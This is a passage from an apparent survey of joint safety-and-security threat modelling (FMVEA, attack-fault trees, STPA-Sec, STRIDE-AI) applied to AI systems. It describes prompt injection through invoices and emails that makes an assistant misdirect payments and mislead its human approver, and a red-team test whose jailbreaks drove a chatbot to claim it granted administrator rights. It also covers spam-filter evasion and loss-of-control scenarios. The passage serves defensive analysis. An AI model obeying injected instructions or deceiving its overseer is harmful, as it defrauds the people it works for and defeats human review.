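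The methods are easier to compare on a single system. Suppose a company has an AI assistant that reads 10,000 invoices a year and prepares the payments. An employee approves each payment before it is sent. The assistant might misread a bank account number, or a fraudster might send an invoice with hidden instructions to pay someone else. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes agents that process emails or financial records as highly vulnerable to this kind of prompt injection.

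### Failure modes and vulnerabilities

The US Department of Defense developed failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in the 1950s to make military equipment more reliable. An engineer divides a system into components, lists the ways each one can fail (its failure modes), and works out the causes and effects of each failure mode. To rank the failure modes, the engineer multiplies three scores, usually from 1 to 10, for how severe the effect is, how often the failure occurs and how hard it is to notice.

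That ranking can mislead a security team. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess, 2018) points out that the occurrence score reflects the likelihood of faults, not of attacks. A failure that scores 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 5 for detection gets 50 points, while one that scores 4, 5 and 5 gets 100, so the engineer would deal with the second one first. But if an attacker can trigger the first failure at will, it should come first.

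Schmittner, Gruber and colleagues, in *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, extend FMEA to failure mode, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA). For each component, the analyst lists failure modes, as in FMEA, and adds threat modes using the six STRIDE categories. A vulnerability corresponds to a failure cause, but it does no harm until someone exploits it, so the analyst must also identify an attacker. The analyst then assesses the effects and severity of failures and attacks in the same way.

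To estimate how likely an attack is, the analyst adds four scores, each from 1 to 3, for a total of 4 to 12. Two scores rate the attacker's motivation (from a chance target to the main target) and capabilities (from low to high). The other two rate how easily an attacker can reach the system over a network and how common its components are.

Schmittner and colleagues tried this on a factory's engine test stand. The stand's measuring devices send readings to a control panel over an internal connection and report their condition to a maintenance system over the mobile phone network. An attacker could impersonate a measuring device on either connection. An insider scores 3 for motivation and 1 for capabilities, while a hacker scores 1 for motivation and 2 for capabilities. The two system properties together add 5 points for the mobile connection and 4 for the internal one. The insider's total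 is therefore 9 on the mobile connection and 8 on the internal one, and the hacker's is 8 and 7.

On the mobile connection, an attacker could send false reports that trigger unnecessary maintenance, which the researchers rate as marginal in severity. On the internal connection, an attacker could block a change of settings, leaving the devices with incompatible instructions that might destroy the engine and the stand. The researchers rate this as catastrophic, although the attack itself scores one point lower than the attack on the mobile connection.

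A drawback of adding up the scores is that a strong motive can make up for skills the attacker doesn't have. The insider, for example, outranks the hacker for the attack on the mobile connection, even though that attack requires a fake base station and the insider has the lowest possible score for capabilities.

FMVEA includes separate scores for the attacker's motivation and capabilities, which is more than most joint methods offer. But nobody has matched its attack scores to failure probabilities, so an analyst can't say whether an attack with 8 points is more or less likely than a fault that occurs once in ten years. Schmittner and colleagues found little data that could help. In one experiment, the security company Trend Micro set up three decoy industrial systems and counted 39 attacks in 28 days, but Schmittner and colleagues advise against using such figures in calculations yet. An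 analyst using FMVEA also considers only one cause at a time, and so can overlook an attack that has several stages.

Engineers have made similar hybrids for cars. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu, Wagner and Luo, 2020) describes SAHARA as a combination of a standard automotive hazard analysis and STRIDE. *An Integrated Failure and Threat Mode and Effect Analysis (FTMEA) Framework* (Armato, Khatun and Fischer, 2026), from Bosch, adds numerical factors for the correlation between failures and threats in automotive chips.

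For the invoice assistant, an FMVEA table would have one row for a misread account number and another for hidden instructions. The analyst would see from the table that both lead to a payment to the wrong account, but would find it harder to see that the same employee is supposed to catch both.

### Fault trees with attack branches

A fault tree has an unwanted event at the top and the failures that could produce it underneath, joined by the same AND and OR nodes as an attack tree. Engineers developed fault trees in the early 1960s, three decades before attack trees.

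*Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) explains that fault trees and attack trees combine probabilities differently at an OR node. In a fault tree, either failure may happen by chance, so the analyst adds the two probabilities and subtracts the overlap. Two independent faults with a probability of 10% each give 10% + 10% − 1% = 19%. In an attack tree, the analyst takes the higher probability, assuming the attacker picks the route most likely to succeed, so two attacks with a 10% chance of success each give 10%.

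Analysts also look for minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events that lead to the event at the top. Nigam and colleagues give an example with three: A alone, B with C, and E with F. A safety engineer would want to make A very unlikely. A security tester can use the same list to decide where to start, because an attacker who can cause A needs nothing else.

Researchers have combined fault trees and attack trees in several ways. In a method from 2009, the analyst attaches an attack tree to a fault at the bottom of a fault tree, such as "door lock fails", to show how someone could cause that fault. Kolb and colleagues object that this treats the system's failure as the attacker's goal. The method suits a criminal who wants to shut down a factory for ransom, but a thief may set off a fire alarm only to release the locks.

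Steiner and Liggesmeyer mix faults and attacks in one tree. They give each fault a probability and each attack a simpler rating, such as low, medium or high, so the analyst doesn't have to invent a precise number for an attacker's behaviour.

Kumar and Stoelinga (2017), in *Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees*, use trees that can also show that events must happen in a certain order, or that a spare part takes over when the first one breaks. Attacker profiles set numbers for each attack step according to the attacker's resources and skills. An analyst can then calculate how long an attack would take, what it would cost, and how likely it is to succeed within a given budget. The analyst can consider a different attacker by changing the profile and keeping the same tree.

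*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) illustrates such a tree with a drone that crashes into a person. The drone can crash because a rotor is damaged or because its path is out of control. A software miscalculation or lost messages can put the path out of control. An attacker can cause the message loss by flooding the connection with traffic, so the attack branch joins the tree at "messages get lost".

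By contrast, *MATRA* (2026), a method for AI agents, puts a harmful impact at the top of each tree and only attacks below it. An analyst who used it for the invoice assistant would include the hidden instructions and leave out the misread account number.

### The invoice assistant in numbers

With invented figures, a joint tree for the invoice assistant looks like this:

- A payment goes to the wrong account (OR)
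  - Accident (AND)
    - The assistant misreads an invoice: 2 a year
    - The approver misses the mistake: 10%
  - Attack (AND)
    - A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden instructions: 20 a year
    - The assistant obeys them: 15%
    - The approver misses the change: 10%

On average, accidents cause 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 wrong payments a year, and attacks cause 20 × 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.3. The total is 0.5 a year, or one every two years. If the events are independent, the chance of at least one wrong payment in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%.

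Now suppose fraudsters learn what the approver checks. They might word the hidden instructions so that the assistant also writes a reassuring summary of the payment, and the approver then misses half of these cases. The attack branch rises to 20 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 1.5 and the total to 1.7. The table compares what the company could do in each situation.

| | Accidents | Attacks | Wrong payments a year | Chance of at least one |
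|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approver misses 10% of both | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 39% |
| … with half as many misreadings | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 33% |
| … with half as many misses by the approver | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 22% |
| Approver misses 10% of accidents and 50% of attacks | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 82% |
| … with half as many misreadings | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 80% |
| … with half as many misses by the approver | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 57% |

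Halving the misreadings prevents only 0.1 wrong payments a year in either situation, though a team that studied accidents alone would probably put its effort there. Both branches go through the approval step, so improving it reduces wrong payments from both, and a decline increases them. If the approver is tired at the end of the month and misses 30% of everything, the original total triples to 1.5 wrong payments a year.

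The figure for the accident branch is more reliable than the figure for the attack branch. The company could measure how many misreadings the approver catches by deliberately adding some to the queue, and the result should hold for a while. A rate measured on last year's attacks may not hold, because fraudsters adapt.

### Bowties and barriers that fail together

A bowtie diagram also shows what happens after the unwanted event. The event is in the middle, with a fault tree of its causes on the left and a tree of possible consequences on the right. The paths between them include barriers, and a cause can lead to the event only if the barrier in front of it fails. For the invoice assistant, the right-hand side might show whether the company notices the wrong payment the same day and whether the bank can still recall it.

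*A new approach that considers cyber security within industrial risk analysis* (Abdo, Kaouk and colleagues, 2017) attaches attack trees to the causes on the left of a bowtie diagram and demonstrates the method on a chemical facility. Each scenario has separate likelihoods for its accidental and deliberate parts, so a manager can see whether a dangerous scenario depends mainly on worn equipment or on an intruder. The diagram represents the attacker only through the likelihood of each attack step, so it doesn't show whether a step is unlikely because it is difficult or because few people would want to try it.

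An attacker also makes barriers harder to assess. In process industries such as chemicals, engineers often use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide whether a plant has enough barriers. They multiply the yearly frequency of a triggering event by the probability that every barrier fails, and compare the result with a target. They usually calculate that probability by multiplying the barriers' individual failure probabilities, which is correct only if the barriers fail independently.

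*Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) shows how an attack undermines this. A plant typically has a control system that runs the process and a separate safety system that can shut it down. A standard strongly recommends keeping the two physically separate, including their sensors and power supplies, but many plants connect them with a data link. An attacker who takes over the control system can use the link to reach the safety system, which trusts messages from the control system.

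Leaving out attacks that go the other way, the formula for the chance that an attacker takes over both systems is:

P(both) = P(C) × [P(S) + P(L) − P(S) × P(L)]

Here C is a successful attack on the control system, S is a successful direct attack on the safety system, and L is a successful attack on the safety system through the link. With invented values of 10% for C, 1% for S and 50% for L, the probability of losing both systems is 0.1 × (0.01 + 0.5 − 0.005), or about 5%. Without the link it would be 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1%, so the link makes losing both about 50 times as likely.

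An approver who reads only the assistant's summary depends on the assistant in a similar way, so hidden instructions that take over the assistant also affect what the approver sees. The company could remove this dependence by showing the approver the original invoice and the bank details it has on record for the supplier.

### STPA-Sec

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts at the other end, with the losses an organisation can't accept. It rests on an accident model by Nancy Leveson, in which accidents come from poor control over a system, often when every component works as its designers intended. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* recommends starting while a system is still only a concept, and includes software and human operators in the analysis. STPA-Sec is the extension to security. Its four steps might go like this for the invoice assistant:

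1. Define the losses, the system states that could lead to them, and the constraints that would prevent those states. One loss is money paid to someone the company doesn't owe. It could follow from an approved payment that matches no genuine invoice, so the constraint is that every approved payment must match one.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, and what feedback comes back. The approver controls whether a payment goes out, and relies on the assistant's summary as feedback.
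3. Find the unsafe control actions. There are four kinds: giving a command that causes harm, failing to give one that is needed, giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. The approver might approve a wrong payment, fail to approve a correct one, approve a payment before anyone has checked the supplier, or let a monthly payment continue after a contract has ended.
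4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about. The approver might approve a wrong payment because the assistant misread the invoice and repeated the mistake in its summary. In STPA-Sec, the analyst also looks for deliberate causes, such as a fraudster's hidden instructions that change both the payment and the summary.

The attacker first appears in the fourth step, and only as the cause of a scenario. No step requires the analyst to record who the attacker is or what resources they have. Yu and colleagues compare this to defending a castle by reinforcing its walls without caring who the enemy is. They see it as an advantage, because one constraint may stop several threats, including some that nobody has thought of. The summary problem supports their view, because an analyst can find it by studying how the approver gets information, without knowing anything about fraudsters.

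Yu and colleagues cite earlier researchers who found that STPA-Sec gives little guidance on scenarios that someone causes deliberately and covers confidentiality poorly. The method also leaves out exchanges of data that aren't directly part of controlling the process. If a fraudster used the assistant to copy the company's list of suppliers, every payment could still be correct, so an analyst who looked only at payment commands might miss the theft.

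Yu and colleagues therefore replaced the control structure with a map of functions and the data flowing between them. They tried both versions on a system that unlocks a car with a smartphone, and found more problems involving information with their version than with the original. Other researchers compared STPA-Sec with CHASSIS, a joint method that uses diagrams of how people might misuse a system, in a study of wireless software updates for cars. STPA-Sec identified more hazards, but CHASSIS was better suited to following information through its life cycle.

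### When safety and security measures help or defeat each other

Kolb and colleagues use four types of relationship between safety and security, taken from an earlier survey. In the first, one depends on the other. For example, an airbag isn't safe if an intruder can easily set it off, however reliable its sensors are. In the second, one measure serves both purposes. An engineer who protects messages with a secret-key code can leave out the checksum and save money. In the third, safety and security measures have no effect on each other, and in the fourth, they conflict.

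The standard example of a conflict between safety and security is a locked door, which keeps burglars out but traps people in a fire. Kolb and colleagues modelled this example in Event-B, a mathematical language for specifying systems. One rule required the door to be open during a fire, and another required it to be closed during a burglary. Both rules can hold only if a fire and a burglary never happen at the same time, an assumption the researchers call unrealistic. Someone therefore has to decide which rule takes priority, or redesign the door.

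Many real conflicts are less obvious. A password on a patient's medical records protects them from thieves but delays a doctor in an emergency. Internet-connected sensors that monitor a power plant's safety also give hackers more ways to break in.

Attackers can also target safety devices. Nigam and colleagues describe an airbag controlled by a "voter", a component that compares signals from several sources, such as a crash sensor and a gyroscope, before it fires the airbag. The voter prevents a single faulty sensor from setting off the airbag, but an attacker who tampers with the voter doesn't need to touch the sensors. Nigam and colleagues recommend that safety engineers tell security engineers where such devices are, ideally before the design is fixed.

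The invoice assistant could have similar conflicts. Suppose the company pays invoices automatically if nobody approves them within three days, so that suppliers don't suffer when an employee is ill. A fraudster could send an invoice just before a public holiday, hoping that nobody would check it in time. Requiring someone to phone the supplier about any change of bank details would help against both misreadings and fraud, but would make some payments late.

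### What the joint methods still lack

Kolb and colleagues searched for model-based joint methods published up to 2020 and narrowed 4,997 results to 14 methods. They left out FMVEA because it uses text tables. Half of the 14 combine fault trees with attack trees. The methods merge existing notations and calculate traditional quantities, such as the average time to a failure or the attacker's chance of success. None introduced a new way to represent or measure how safety and security affect each other.

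The definitions were also weak. The earlier survey treats reinforcement as mutual, but Kolb and colleagues found that it can go in only one direction. Only five of the methods, including attack-fault trees and Event-B, could express all four types of relationship. Nobody had carried out a large case study. The biggest attack-fault tree in their comparison had 24 gates (the nodes, such as AND and OR, that join events).

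The company can use a joint tree to estimate how many wrong payments a stricter check would prevent, but not how many genuine suppliers would be paid late, because the tree has only one unwanted event at the top. Kolb and colleagues suggest giving such trees two top events, one for safety and one for security.

Another survey, *Model-driven Engineering of Safety and Security Systems* (Mashkoor, Egyed and Wille, 2020), classified 95 papers published between 1992 and 2018 and found no agreement on which method to use. Formal methods, which prove properties of a design mathematically, were the most common, with 23 papers, but those papers used many different techniques. STPA and related methods came second, with seven.

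Later research has filled some of the gaps in attack-fault trees. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) gives a fast algorithm for finding every attack that no other beats on all measures. There may be several such attacks, because an attack that is better by one measure can be worse by another. *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) adds defences and a formal language for questions such as whether an attack alone can bring down a system or something must also fail. Its case studies come from a smart electricity grid and aerospace. Neither paper provides the missing data on how often people attack.

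### Applications to AI systems

Researchers have applied STPA to AI more often than the other joint methods. The survey *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) found many studies that combined it with other techniques, including STPA-Sec, bowties and fault trees. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) offers guidelines for applying STPA to machine learning, and considers losses beyond the deaths and physical damage that safety engineers usually consider. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) similarly adapts STPA's terms, so that a hazard can be a system that produces faulty information, and a constraint can require the system to avoid this or warn the user.

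*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) contains one of the clearest applications to an AI agent. The agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar, and has tools to list events, change them and send emails. In the main example, a user books a clinic appointment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells colleagues about the appointment in the email explaining why. Nobody attacked the agent, and each tool worked as intended.

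The researchers listed the people affected, what each of them values, and how the agent could damage it. They turned the results into rules that software outside the model can enforce. For example, an email must not contain anything private to people other than its recipient, and every change to an event must be followed by an email to each attendee. The software can block an action, require it, allow it without asking, or ask the user to confirm.

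Doshi and colleagues tested the idea by modelling the system in Alloy, a language in which a program can check every possible sequence of steps up to a chosen length. The program quickly found sequences that leaked private data without the rules, but found none once the rules were added. The agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people under the rules. The researchers had not yet built the software that would enforce the rules on a working agent. The guarantee also depends on correct labels for which data is private. The researchers expect that a company can trust the labels on its own tools, but think an open market of tools would need further safeguards.

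They mention attackers several times and cite a case in which injected instructions led a coding agent to publish private files, but they don't profile any attacker. This matters little for the leak they studied, because the rule blocks a private email whether the model made a mistake or obeyed someone's hidden instructions. A profile would matter more for the labels, because a company would need some idea of who might want to supply a tool with false labels.

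Other studies concern AI systems that escape human control. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) give prompts for identifying how an AI component could make each part of a control loop fail. They demonstrate the prompts on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The prompts are organised by part of the loop, not by type of attacker, although the researchers say STPA works equally well for security. They haven't yet covered systems with several AI agents or systems that modify themselves. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, studies an agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and might itself leak the company's code.

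*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives constraints for the organisation around a model. One requires safeguards to always match the model's actual capabilities. If the model becomes too capable for its safeguards, the system must detect this and either strengthen them or restrict what the model can do. A developer could apply this constraint without deciding whether the danger comes from the model, a careless user or an attacker.

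Attackers are more prominent in research on medical devices. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) uses STPA-Sec to trace threats through a device's hardware, software and human operators. *SAMD* (2026) presents a tool for finding ways someone could feed false data to a device that uses machine learning. It also compares earlier tools and reports that one of them, WebSTAMP, has limited ability to automate the search for outside threats. This kind of analysis mainly produces scenarios showing how an attack could cause harm. An analyst would have to assess separately which scenarios are worth an attacker's effort.

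*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) applies failure mode analysis to AI. Its method, AI-FMEA, lists failures with their causes, the signals that reveal them and the controls that limit them. The causes include poor data, model errors, broken tools, weak organisational processes and "adversarial conditions". Attackers are therefore one cause among several, and the method omits the scores for their motivation and capabilities that FMVEA would require. This omission could matter when a failure has more than one possible source. For example, a change in the documents that an AI system consults can alter its answers, and the right response depends on whether an employee made a careless edit or someone planted false information.

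NVIDIA's *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) argues for treating safety and security together because safety means preventing harm, and security weaknesses in an agent can cause harm. A more practical obstacle is that STPA takes a lot of expert labour, and some researchers now use language models to do part of the work.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool of that kind. The hazards it identifies include an unlogged call to the model, a report emailed with unresolved errors, and two parts of an analysis that come from different versions of the model without anyone noticing. Another is that an attacker could tamper with the description of the system under study to steer the analysis away from a real weakness.

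## Threat-modelling frameworks made for AI systems

Machine-learning researchers began describing attackers in the 2000s, when many researchers were studying spam filters and intrusion detection. Their descriptions were mathematical and included little about people. Engineers have since adapted STRIDE, attack catalogues and lists of assets to AI systems, and some newer frameworks cover accidents as well as attacks.

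### The attacker in machine-learning research

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sorts attacks on a learning system by three properties. Influence is causative if the attacker alters the data the system learns from, and exploratory if they only probe or study the system. Specificity runs from targeted to indiscriminate. The security violation is a loss of integrity if harmful inputs get through, or of availability if the system makes too many errors to be usable.

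The running example is an intrusion detection system, which learns to tell normal network traffic from break-ins. If an attacker feeds it misleading traffic during training so that it ignores a particular exploit, the attack is causative and targeted, and it violates integrity. An attacker might also make the system reject so many legitimate connections that the administrator switches it off. This attack is also causative, but it is indiscriminate and violates availability.

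Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, review a fuller model with four parts:

- Goal covers the type of violation (including loss of privacy), whether the attacker is after particular users or inputs, and whether any wrong answer will do.
- Knowledge covers the training data, the features the model looks at, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. An attacker who knows all of these makes a white-box attack.
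- Capability covers which data the attacker can alter, and within what limits. Someone who disguises malware, for example, has to keep it working.
- Strategy is the best attack available, given the other three.

Researchers call an attack "black-box" if the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Biggio and Roli point out that even this attacker knows something about the system. For example, anyone attacking a program that identifies animals can guess that it was trained on pictures of animals.

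"Capability" has a narrower meaning here than in NIST's guide to risk assessment. It covers what an attacker can change, but not their money, staff or expertise.

### An attack as an optimisation problem

Suppose a spammer wants to get an email past a filter. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, write this kind of attack as:

x* = arg min ĝ(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

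- x⁰ is the original email, written as a list of numbers that record, for instance, which words it contains.
- x is any altered version of the email, and x* is the best one.
- g(x) is the filter's score for an email. The filter delivers the email if the score is below zero and blocks it otherwise.
- ĝ(x) is the spammer's estimate of that score. If the spammer knows the filter perfectly, ĝ and g are the same.
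- d(x, x⁰) is the distance between the altered email and the original, such as the number of words changed.
- d_max is the largest distance allowed.
- "arg min" means the x that gives the lowest score.

Suppose every email starts with a score of −2 (the numbers here are invented). The filter adds 4 points for "free" and 3 for "prize", and subtracts 2 for each of "meeting", "agenda" and "regards". An email offering a free prize scores −2 + 4 + 3 = 5, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer can change only one word, misspelling "free" lowers the score the most, to 1, but the filter still blocks the email. With two changes, the spammer can also misspell "prize", and the email gets through with −2. If readers have to see both words spelled correctly, the spammer can only add words, and needs all three harmless words to reach −1.

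The spammer aims for the lowest possible score because a defender could stop an email that only just passes by moving the threshold slightly.

In a more complicated model, no single word has a fixed number of points, so the attacker can use the gradient, which shows how to change the input to move the score fastest. They take a small step in the direction that lowers the score, recalculate and repeat, staying within d_max. An attacker who can't see inside the model can collect similar data, train a substitute and attack that. Biggio and colleagues also add a term to the formula that favours inputs resembling legitimate ones, because the estimate ĝ is unreliable for inputs unlike the training data. They tested the approach on detectors of malicious PDF files, where an attacker can add content but not easily remove it, and found the detectors easy to evade.

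The formula describes what someone could do to the filter, but not who would do it. Biggio and colleagues say the distance should reflect the attacker's effort or cost, but the analyst still has to choose d_max, and the model doesn't connect it to anyone's budget. A student and a criminal gang could both change two words. The goal in the formula is just the error the attacker wants, so the formula is the same whether the attacker is after money or revenge. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Huang, Joseph and colleagues, discusses how the application limits an attacker's options, which rules out some attacks but doesn't identify who might carry out the rest.

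### The strongest attacker or a realistic one

Security researchers often assume the attacker knows the target perfectly, partly because a test with a weak attack proves little. Biggio and Roli describe a detector of malicious PDF files whose developers tried to fool it in 2013. The developers' most aggressive method worked on only 0.025% of malicious files, which they credited to the detector's nonlinear design. Later gradient-based attacks got past detectors of this kind, whereas the original attack was only strong enough to fool linear ones.

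Biggio and Roli recommend testing systems under the same worst-case assumptions and plotting how accuracy falls as the attack gets stronger. The model that is most accurate on ordinary inputs may lose accuracy fastest under attack. A perfect-knowledge test can also give an upper limit on the damage, but only if the tester finds the most damaging attack, and gradient methods sometimes get stuck before finding it.

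Keeping the model secret is a weak defence. Barreno and colleagues assume that attackers know the learning algorithm, as is standard in security, and warn that a few well-chosen probes may then reveal much of what the system has learned. Attackers also invent new methods, so preparing only for past attacks is not enough. After filters learned to read spam text, spammers put the text in images, then added visual noise when filters learned to read the images.

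In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue from real-world evidence that few attackers work like this. Attackers use simple tactics against systems with machine learning, they argue, so security staff have given elaborate attacks low priority. One of their case studies covers 100 phishing pages designed to evade detection. They call for precise threat models that take account of cost.

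According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), an outside attacker normally can't see the gradients of a deployed network intrusion detector or send it test inputs. The features of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. The paper describes most defences against gradient attacks as resource-heavy for the little protection they give in this field.

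*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) checks supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, for problems. One is that the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants. Another is that academics attacked a working product without malice, which leaves it unclear who else would want to attack it.

An attacker may not need gradients to get the same result as a gradient attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that they could try random changes, keep the best one and repeat. This would probably take more attempts but requires less knowledge. The absence of known gradient attacks is also weak evidence that they don't happen, since defenders may not notice the ones that succeed.

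Each assumption seems right for a different decision. A developer who wants to know whether a defence works should test it against the strongest attack available. A company deciding whether to pay for that defence should also ask who would attack the system and whether those attackers have an easier option. A fraudster who can get a refund by claiming a parcel never arrived has no reason to study the retailer's model. With chatbots and agents, the gap between the two assumptions is smaller because anyone can write a prompt injection in plain English.

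### Microsoft's intentional and unintentional failures

In 2019 Microsoft and researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center published a list of the ways machine-learning systems fail. It includes 11 intentional failures, among them poisoning, model stealing and attacks through suppliers. Most don't require the attacker to break into anything.

The six unintentional failures are reward hacking (where a system meets its stated objective in a way nobody wanted), harmful side effects, a change in conditions after training, naturally occurring inputs that fool the model, common corruptions such as blur or fog, and incomplete testing. The robot that blinds itself to avoid seeing any mess does not clearly fit any of NIST's four threat sources, but it counts as reward hacking in this list.

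An analyst can use the two lists to check that a design review covers both intentional and unintentional failures, but may find it harder to decide which list an actual incident belongs on. For example, a system might misread a road sign because somebody deliberately put a sticker on it or because the sign was dirty. The lists also don't describe the people behind the intentional failures.

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* gives more attention to attackers. A team first identifies what it wants to protect, including users' safety and their trust in the system, and then studies how the system actually works. It then asks who the adversary is, what they want and how the system could help them. The team also considers accidental misuse, such as users mistaking a guess for expert judgement or assuming that safeguards exist where they don't.

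Microsoft advises against ranking risks by multiplying impact and likelihood when a system has a very large number of users. If people use a system two billion times a day, a failure that occurs once in a million uses happens 2,000 times a day. Microsoft therefore recommends setting priorities by impact and using likelihood to choose the response. A rare but severe failure might go to a human reviewer, while a frequent one needs an automatic control. A small company with little money and 20 severe risks would still have to decide which to deal with first.

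### STRIDE for AI

Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani published one of two separate frameworks called STRIDE-AI in the early 2020s. The analyst lists the assets that developers produce at each stage of a model's life, from requirements to maintenance, and uses failure mode and effects analysis to work out how each could fail. The analyst then matches the failures to STRIDE categories by the security property each one violates. Wrong labels in the training data, for example, violate its integrity, which corresponds to tampering. Because the analysis starts from failures, it can include an employee's labelling mistakes as well as sabotage. In *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) object that analysts must do the matching by hand, and that the evaluation covered only one use case and involved no users.

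The other framework comes from Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*. It has six phases: defining the scope, finding the assets, modelling the threats, assessing vulnerabilities, testing by attack, and reporting. For the threat-modelling phase, they give each STRIDE category a new meaning:

| STRIDE category | Meaning for AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Impersonating a model | A service offers free access to a well-known model and records users' code |
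| Tampering | Poisoning data or a model | Someone plants a backdoor through the training data |
| Repudiation | Losing track of where outputs came from | Someone disables the logs, so nobody can trace a harmful answer |
| Information disclosure | Recovering training data | Repeated questions to a medical model reveal patients' details |
| Denial of service | Exhausting resources | Inputs make the model use as much energy and time as possible |
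| Elevation of privilege | Bypassing safety training | A jailbreak gets the model to write prohibited content |

The analyst scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. Likelihood depends on the expertise, resources and tools an attack needs. An attack that anyone can carry out with automated tools scores 5, regardless of how many people would want to.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried the framework on a chatbot built on Llama-3-8b, which answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They wrote 50 attack prompts in five categories and ran each three times, for 150 attempts. An attempt succeeded if the chatbot went beyond its job, revealed its operator's instructions or produced prohibited content. One email contained a fake system message, and the chatbot replied that it had given an "angry customer" administrator rights.

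They then removed formatting code from the retrieved text and put markers around customers' emails, so that the model would treat the contents as text and not as instructions. Overall attack success fell from 80% to 15%:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Direct jailbreak | 70% | 10% |
| Instructions split into fragments | 90% | 20% |
| Manipulated context | 80% | 15% |
| Escalating role-play | 85% | 20% |
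| Instructions in retrieved documents | 75% | 10% |

Some of these percentages don't match a whole number of the 30 attempts in each category, so they are probably rounded. The risk score fell from 20 (4 × 5, critical) to 10 (2 × 5, medium).

That reduction may overstate the protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each email has a 15% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten emails works is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. An attacker might also write new prompts to get round the markers, which the case study doesn't report testing. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that one case study with one model can't show how well the framework works elsewhere, and that different analysts may give different scores.

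*ASTRIDE* (2025) keeps STRIDE's six categories and adds a seventh, A, for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, poisoned context, unsafe use of tools and interference with the agent's reasoning. Bandara, Hass and colleagues argue that STRIDE doesn't capture these threats well. Still, STRIDE's elevation of privilege category was enough to reveal prompt injection in the refund assistant. The new category is probably most useful as a reminder for teams that wouldn't otherwise consider these attacks.

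ASTRIDE also automates the analysis. Three image-reading models examine a system diagram separately, and a language model combines their findings into one list of threats. Bandara and colleagues automatically generated about 1,200 annotated diagrams, using two-thirds to train the image models and the rest for validation and testing. Good results on such data show that the models can reproduce the generated annotations, but finding the threats in a company's real system could be harder, especially if its diagram is out of date.

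### Starting with assets

Von der Assen and colleagues built a tool called ThreatFinderAI around the things an organisation wants to protect. Its method has seven steps, shown here for the retailer's refund assistant:

1. Choose a key asset and the property that matters most, such as the integrity of refund decisions.
2. Draw the system, including stages that a supplier handles, such as collecting the data for a ready-made model.
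3. Extract the list of assets from the diagram. The tool does this automatically, because each of its 72 diagram symbols has a label.
4. Look up threats to those assets in public catalogues from OWASP, MITRE and the EU's cybersecurity agency.
5. Decide which of the suggested threats apply.
6. Choose countermeasures, again with suggestions from the catalogues.
7. Estimate the remaining risk in money.

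In the last step, an expert gives best and worst cases for the loss from one event and for the number of events, with a confidence level for each. The tool models the losses with a log-normal distribution, which allows for a few very large losses, and the number of events with a Poisson distribution, which is common for counts. It then runs 100,000 simulations and reports an optimistic, a middle and a pessimistic result.

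The simulation shows how much the expert's uncertainty matters, but it can't correct a bad estimate. If the retailer's expert doesn't know whether to expect two frauds a year or 20, the average loss could differ by a factor of ten. The expert would need some view of who might attack and why, but the tool has no separate step for that.

Asset-centred analysis is also useful when a company builds an agent from other people's components. The company may not be able to inspect a supplier's model, but it can write down its assumptions about the model and work out which assets would be at risk if they were wrong. It can also work out which assets ordinary software flaws put at risk, so a stolen password and a poisoned dataset appear in one analysis if they threaten the same asset.

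*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 1,200 past incidents into 29 groups of vulnerabilities and scores each group by likelihood and impact, using a formula that gives extra weight to severe risks. It then adjusts the score for the setting, governance, technical exposure, deployment and remaining risk, but not for the attacker's resources or motives. If a bank and a hobby website had the same technical exposure, the score would have to account for their different attackers in some other way.

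### Catalogues and taxonomies

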